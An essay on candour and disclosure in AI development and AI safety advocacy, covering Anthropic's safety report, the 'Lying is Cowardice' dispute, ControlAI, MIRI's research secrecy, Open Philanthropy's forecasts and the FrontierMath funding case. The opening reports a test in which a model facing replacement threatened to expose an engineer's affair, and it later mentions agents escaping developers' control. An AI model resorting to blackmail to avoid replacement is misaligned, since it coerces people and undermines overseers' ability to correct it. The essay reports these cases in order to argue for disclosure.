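In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page safety report. In one test, researchers gave the model access to an invented company's emails, which revealed that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair. When the researchers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences, it often threatened to expose the affair. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, reports that some people on social media said results like these made them distrust both the model and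 Anthropic. Goldman worries that other companies will respond by revealing less.

There is little sign that this backlash silenced anyone. Goldman's own examples of secretive behaviour came before it. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its report weeks late, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April without one. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index did fall that year, though partly for other reasons. By October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its own agents, some at least as strange as Anthropic's blackmail test. Anthropic's candour evidently didn't ruin it, since it went on to sell shares to the public.

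Lawsuits may discourage candour more than headlines do. OpenAI admitted that it lost control of agents more than 80 times, and California is now using that admission as evidence against the company. Lawyers who read the complaint will advise their clients to admit less.

Aviation has a well-tested compromise between disclosure and silence. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them and publishes the lessons without names. A pilot who reports promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar system would help AI developers learn from one another's failures, but it would be much less useful for judging a particular developer's aims, because readers wouldn't know which developer had failed.

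Readers can give a developer credit for reporting a failure quickly and still criticise what it did before and afterwards. When Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to report the Medicare breach, he was criticising the delay, not the disclosure. A developer that expects criticism mainly for delay has a reason to report the next breach sooner.

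## Do AI safety organisations meet the same standard?

Groups such as ControlAI and the Midas Project accuse AI developers of saying one thing and doing another. Safety organisations have no models to sell, but they need donors and want officials to take them seriously. Some also rely on the developers for money or access, so they too have reasons to leave things out of their public statements. A safety organisation that does this can't cause as much damage as a company that launches a dangerous model. But outsiders depend on these groups to tell them when a company is misleading them, and have few others to ask.

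### Asking for less than you want

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (October 2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour accused many people in AI safety of misleading the public. Leahy ran Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and Alfour worked there with him. They said they kept hearing that it would be great if work towards AGI stopped, but that it won't, and that anyone who asks for this will look extreme and lose influence over smaller measures. On this reasoning, an advocate should argue for the smaller measures and be tactical about the rest, without saying anything false.

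Leahy and Alfour count this as lying, in Alfour's broad sense, because it predictably leaves listeners with false beliefs. Their main example was support for responsible scaling policies, the kind of conditional promise that Anthropic had made a month earlier. They said many researchers endorsed these policies much more loudly than they admitted wanting a complete stop. As a result, when Leahy and Alfour argued for a stop, people told them that most of the safety community disagreed and thought there was an acceptable way to continue.

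This can happen even if everyone says only true things. Suppose 60 of 100 experts want development to stop, but 45 of those 60 publicly support only a milder rule, as do the other 40. A minister hears 15 experts ask for a stop and concludes that they are a fringe. An expert who would speak up if a third of the others did will stay quiet, although most experts want a stop.

The essay accused Paul Christiano of "the loudest silence". Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team, now METR, had promoted scaling policies. He replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk. He usually added that slowing down would be costly and politically difficult, so he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger.

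Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who said he was friendly with many of the people the essay attacked, called it misleading about their beliefs. Leahy and Alfour had written that many of them privately thought there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying unless progress stopped. Greenblatt answered that many of them thought other policies could bring the risk below 10%. He put the overall chance of doom at about 35% and thought that well-implemented scaling policies, required by a regulator, could reduce it to under 5%, though he hadn't considered these numbers carefully. He also thought the essay didn't clearly distinguish between different kinds of pause. Halting only the largest training runs might achieve little if chips and methods kept improving, whereas halting chip production would do more but be extremely hard to arrange.

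This is the most damaging reply, because an expert who thinks strict regulation would work isn't hiding anything by asking for it. But Greenblatt was defending rules that a regulator would enforce, while the policies in circulation were voluntary. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which supports Leahy and Alfour's distrust of voluntary policies more than it supports their account of their opponents' beliefs.

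Their evidence for those beliefs came from private conversations. In 2024 MIRI also reported that many people at more pragmatic organisations agreed with it in private but softened the message in public. Both groups want development to stop, so both have reason to interpret a sympathetic remark as agreement.

Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano, objected to the accusation of bad faith. He argued that if people treat an opponent's words as moves in a game, they can't take any of them at face value, and discussion becomes almost impossible. He thought nobody should make that accusation without very strong evidence, and that the essay offered very little about Christiano. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay added that campaigning for a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it might pass, provided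 they don't misrepresent their preference elsewhere.

The minimum-wage example seems right to me as a rule for advocates, but it permits less than many of them might like.

It covers an advocate who doesn't mention the larger wish, but not one who denies it when asked. Evan Hubinger, who already worked at Anthropic, showed in the comments that an honest answer need not concede much. He wrote that he would press a magic button to stop all progress towards AGI for 50 years. He still didn't think people should call publicly for a pause, because he doubted that a generic pause would be good policy.

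Direct questions are a better test of honesty than campaign slogans, though the answers can still be hard to interpret. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed to a US Senate hearing at which a senator asked witnesses about apocalyptic risks from AI. Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, replied that he didn't know. One commenter first thought Matheny was answering a question about timing, but after hearing more about the exchange, agreed that he seemed to have deliberately avoided the subject. But nobody in the discussion knew what Matheny believed, and his answer may have been truthful.

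### The critics' own candour

ControlAI, whose members were then anonymous, was campaigning against scaling policies at the time of the essay's call for others to be open. It hired a truck to circle London's Parliament Square, showing a video in which Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover. Neyman asked Leahy and Alfour to disclose any connection to the group. Another commenter defended anonymous political speech because people may need protection from unfair retaliation. ControlAI's website then named Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as its director. It had not done so on 18 October, six days before the essay appeared.

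The essay never mentioned ControlAI, so a reader who came across both could easily have taken them for two independent groups with the same complaint. That is misleading by the essay's own definition, though anonymity didn't make the campaign's arguments wrong. ControlAI later argued against secrecy. Its *Designing the DIP*, which sets out its plan for lobbying lawmakers, criticises other plans for working "secretively, slowly, and undemocratically" and lists being public as an essential property of a good plan.

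Habryka and a former Conjecture employee discussed the essay in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. The former employee had since moved to Washington and become more sympathetic to people there who say little about extinction. They had heard that a congressional office took someone less seriously for raising it. They also thought the usual careful language about balancing AI's great potential against its great risks fails to convey that the speaker is frightened.

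Habryka was more worried about hidden relationships. He had often heard that people in Washington recruited friends who shared their concerns into important policy jobs, asked them to keep the connection quiet and punished those who talked. Many of these people belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. One of its largest donors had been Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in a huge fraud in 2022. Habryka argued that after FTX the public had good reason to want to know who was connected to whom. He also feared that officials who discovered a hidden network would distrust everyone who might belong to it.

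Asking other people to hide a connection is worse than not mentioning it oneself, because it removes outsiders' means of finding out. Acquaintances in AI governance had asked the former employee to play down a friendship.

Both speakers also doubted that Conjecture met its own standard. Habryka said that Alfour had pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI, on the grounds that public criticism made diplomacy harder. The former employee had heard a somewhat different version from Conjecture, but agreed that the company often left out information knowing that this would mislead people. These accounts suggest that moderates are not the only ones tempted to be tactical, though they do not refute the essay.

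Alfour (2026) returned to the argument in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, with results from ControlAI's campaign. He wrote that policy experts had told ControlAI it couldn't talk to politicians about extinction, and that the experts were wrong. In little more than a year, ControlAI had briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had supported its campaign. He thought the AI safety field had spent a decade inventing respectable alternatives to telling people about the danger.

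A critic of Alfour's post counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 signatories. An unrelated motion about chatbots had attracted 33. The critic looked up five of the 35 and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. Alfour replied that the post was about avoidance, and that the House of Lords had held two debates on the subject in January. The signatures are good evidence that lawmakers will listen to talk of extinction, which the experts had reportedly denied, but weak evidence that speaking bluntly leads to legislation.

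The statement says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, but it calls only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". ControlAI wants a ban, so it too was collecting signatures for less than it wants. This isn't deceptive, because ControlAI states its larger aim openly, but the commenter made the same defence with the minimum wage.

Habryka objected to an earlier ControlAI campaign against deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people). He thought it exaggerated the harm, and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading. He wrote in a post that ControlAI began with short campaigns, including that one, to start raising funds, and turned to a sustained campaign on extinction once it had the money. His frank admission helps explain the behaviour of other small organisations.

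### Research nobody else could read

MIRI kept most of its work secret for several years before it became one of the field's bluntest public voices. It announced in *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018) that most of its results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, which they would usually do only if they expected a specific benefit to safety.

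Part of the reason was that the research might be dangerous to publish. MIRI was trying to understand the basic concepts behind AI that people could safely direct, and it couldn't predict where an insight would lead. MIRI said an insight might be like interval arithmetic, which calculates upper and lower bounds on an answer and so makes a calculation more trustworthy without making it faster. That kind of insight would be harmless to publish. But MIRI feared its work might turn out to be more like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the invention of programs that can.

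MIRI's other reasons were more ordinary. It was in a hurry, and explaining half-finished ideas took time. Its researchers also reported that they thought more freely in private, because they no longer had to decide in advance whether each idea would be safe to share. MIRI said this helped even when the fears about sharing later looked "paranoid or silly". So the policy was not a claim that MIRI had discovered something dangerous. MIRI admitted that the policy would make collaboration with outside researchers harder.

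Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, saw the policy as a useful experiment, telling Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that it would generate data about the consequences of taking such a step. It may have generated less than he hoped, because the people who would have studied the data couldn't see the research. *MIRI's 2024 End of Year Update* reports that MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, after concluding that such work, at MIRI and elsewhere, was going far too slowly to prevent disaster.

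That admission is credible because it reflects badly on the research MIRI had asked donors to support. But outsiders still can't tell whether the secret work was dangerous, unsuccessful or both, because secrecy would have hidden failure as well as danger.

MIRI began campaigning publicly for a worldwide shutdown in 2023, and says it considered and rejected advice to be more diplomatic. It says it speaks bluntly partly for strategic reasons, because it thinks other organisations do not and that nothing milder would persuade governments to act so drastically. Giving up the research it had done for most of its history is decent evidence that MIRI believes its own warning, although a new and urgent mission also helps with fundraising.

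Publishing an argument doesn't make its conclusion easy to test. Critics complain that MIRI's forecast of extinction includes too few predictions about the years beforehand for anyone to find out in time that it is wrong. Its defenders answer that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it, as when a chess program plays a beginner. People can predict the result in chess because they have watched such programs win thousands of games. MIRI has no similar record to support its forecast, but publishing the argument at least lets critics examine its reasoning.

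### Warnings with secret reasons

Secrecy causes more trouble when an organisation asks people to act on a claim without giving its reasons. Suppose researchers think AGI is close because two known techniques would work together in a way nobody has tried. If they publish the reason, somebody may try it, but if they publish only the warning, outsiders can't tell it from a rumour, a mistake or a fundraising pitch.

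Readers who dismiss such warnings outright will sometimes punish people for being responsible, but believing them gives every organisation a way to avoid criticism. People close to the field have proposed two ways to resolve this dilemma.

One option is for the organisation to show its secret reasons to an arbiter whom both it and its critics trust, who then reports how strong they are. Suppose that, of 100 warnings, 30 rest on good secret reasons and 70 on weak ones. If the arbiter endorses 90% of the good ones and 20% of the weak ones, 27 of the 41 endorsed warnings are sound, so an endorsement raises a reader's confidence in a warning from 30% to 66%. If the arbiter is a friend of the organisation and endorses 60% of the weak ones instead, an endorsement raises that confidence only to 39%.

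That is difficult in a field where many experts know one another, and the arbiter must also understand the subject and keep the secret. The UK AI Security Institute might be suitable, since it already has technical staff and experience with confidential material. But an arbiter can only judge the reasons it sees, so if an organisation leaves out the best counterargument, the arbiter will have to think of it.

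The other remedy is to publish the conclusion and the kinds of reasons behind it. An organisation could say that it puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 40%, that about half of its case rests on technical ideas it won't describe, and that the rest comes from past trends and surveys, which it will describe. Outsiders could then check the public half, discount the secret half as they saw fit, and compare the forecast with what happens.

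Even a conclusion published without its reasoning can reveal information. American officials justified the Space Shuttle as a cheap way into orbit, but Soviet analysts found that the figures didn't support this. The Soviet Union suspected a secret military purpose, so it built its own shuttle. If there had been such a purpose, the Soviet effort to work out what the Americans knew might have revealed it.

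Still, a probability and a rough account of its sources will seldom reveal a technique, so organisations should normally publish both. The arbiter is worth using when an organisation issues a warning to support a major measure, such as a new law or a large grant. The organisation could also leave a dated, sealed copy of its reasons with the arbiter, to be published once the danger has passed. This would stop it from improving its reasons afterwards, though it wouldn't help anyone decide today.

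### What a funder believed

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell, which recommends charities to the public. GiveWell publishes its calculations in great detail because strangers have to decide whether to follow its advice. Open Philanthropy mainly advised one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who could ask it directly for its reasoning.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both organisations, explained in 2016 why Open Philanthropy would publish less. He said that public explanations took a lot of staff time, frank comments could hurt the groups it funded, and the most useful criticism tended to come from people who already knew a subject well. He also feared that staff would avoid good but unusual grants because they were hard to defend in writing.

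These are fair reasons for saying less about a single grant. They are weaker reasons for saying less about the beliefs that guide hundreds of grants, because a funder that supports much of a field affects what everybody in it chooses to study. Open Philanthropy published long reports on AI, but people still disagree about whether those reports described the beliefs behind its spending.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that Open Philanthropy had held bad beliefs about AI. He cited a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when somebody could afford it. Her median date was about 2050. He also cited Joe Carlsmith's estimate of roughly 5% for the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. Yudkowsky recalled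 staff telling him that such views would govern MIRI's chances of a grant. He asked for evidence that people who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, had controlled large sums before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

He also accused Oxford's effective altruists, and in their case the answer was fairly clear. In 2017, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked well-known colleagues for their forecasts. The eight median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of them was 2034.

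| Forecast | Made in | Figure | Public since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Oxford forecasts of AGI | 2017 | 2034 (median of medians) | Apparently 2025 |
| Cotra, transformative AI | 2020 | About 2050 | 2020 |
| Carlsmith, catastrophe by 2070 | 2021 | About 5% | 2021 |
| Carlsmith, revised | 2022 | Over 10% | 2022 |
| Cotra, revised | 2022 | About 2040 | 2022 |

Ord's figures show that Oxford did not believe what Yudkowsky said it believed. But they also support a different complaint, that the shorter forecasts seem to have stayed private for eight years while the longer one shaped public discussion. Someone else remembers a confidential talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously. They reportedly asked the audience to keep this quiet because they feared convincing people that AI was important without convincing them that it was dangerous.

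The evidence on Open Philanthropy is mixed. Cotra and Carlsmith both revised their estimates in Yudkowsky's direction before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy also recommended about $7.7 million for MIRI in 2020, when much of MIRI's research was secret. One reply to Yudkowsky's post said staff published the reports to advance discussion. It also said the forecasts made little difference to technical grants because people prefer to act on the scenarios they can most easily influence.

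That preference can be rational. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 25% chance of AGI within 15 years, and that a grant does four times as much good if AGI comes that soon. Then 57% of the grant's expected good comes from the early scenario. The funder might spend most of its money on that scenario while sincerely publishing a much later median date. The reports and the list of grants therefore cannot settle what the staff believed. Internal memos comparing the grants they made with those they refused would be more useful.

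In the same thread, Owen Cotton-Barratt called the reports earnest attempts to work out the truth in public. Yudkowsky agreed that they were earnest, but thought the conclusions suited Open Philanthropy's funders and friends. He has a stake too, since MIRI wanted Open Philanthropy's money and lost the argument about what to fund. But applicants do try to guess what a funder wants to hear. If a funder publishes a late date for AGI but plans for an early one, it should disclose that plainly, or researchers may spend years preparing for the wrong scenario.

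### Who paid for the test

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress, published FrontierMath, a set of very hard, original mathematics problems meant to test how well AI could reason. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch updated its paper the same day to say that OpenAI had supported the work.

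Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. After people complained on LessWrong in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see all but 50 of the solutions, which Epoch kept back. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems.

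There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated. The public version of o3 solved about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but that test used a different version of the model, less computing power and a different selection of problems. Still, readers in December could not allow for Epoch's relationship with OpenAI, because they learned of it only as the result came out. Until then, they would have assumed Epoch had no connection to the companies it was measuring.

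Epoch's conduct was much less serious than hiding a security breach, and it corrected the record within weeks of the complaints. But it made the omission because it had signed a contract that required it. An evaluator can avoid such omissions by refusing any agreement that stops it from naming who paid for a test and who has seen the answers. It may lose some contracts as a result, but its willingness to lose them would make its results easier to believe.
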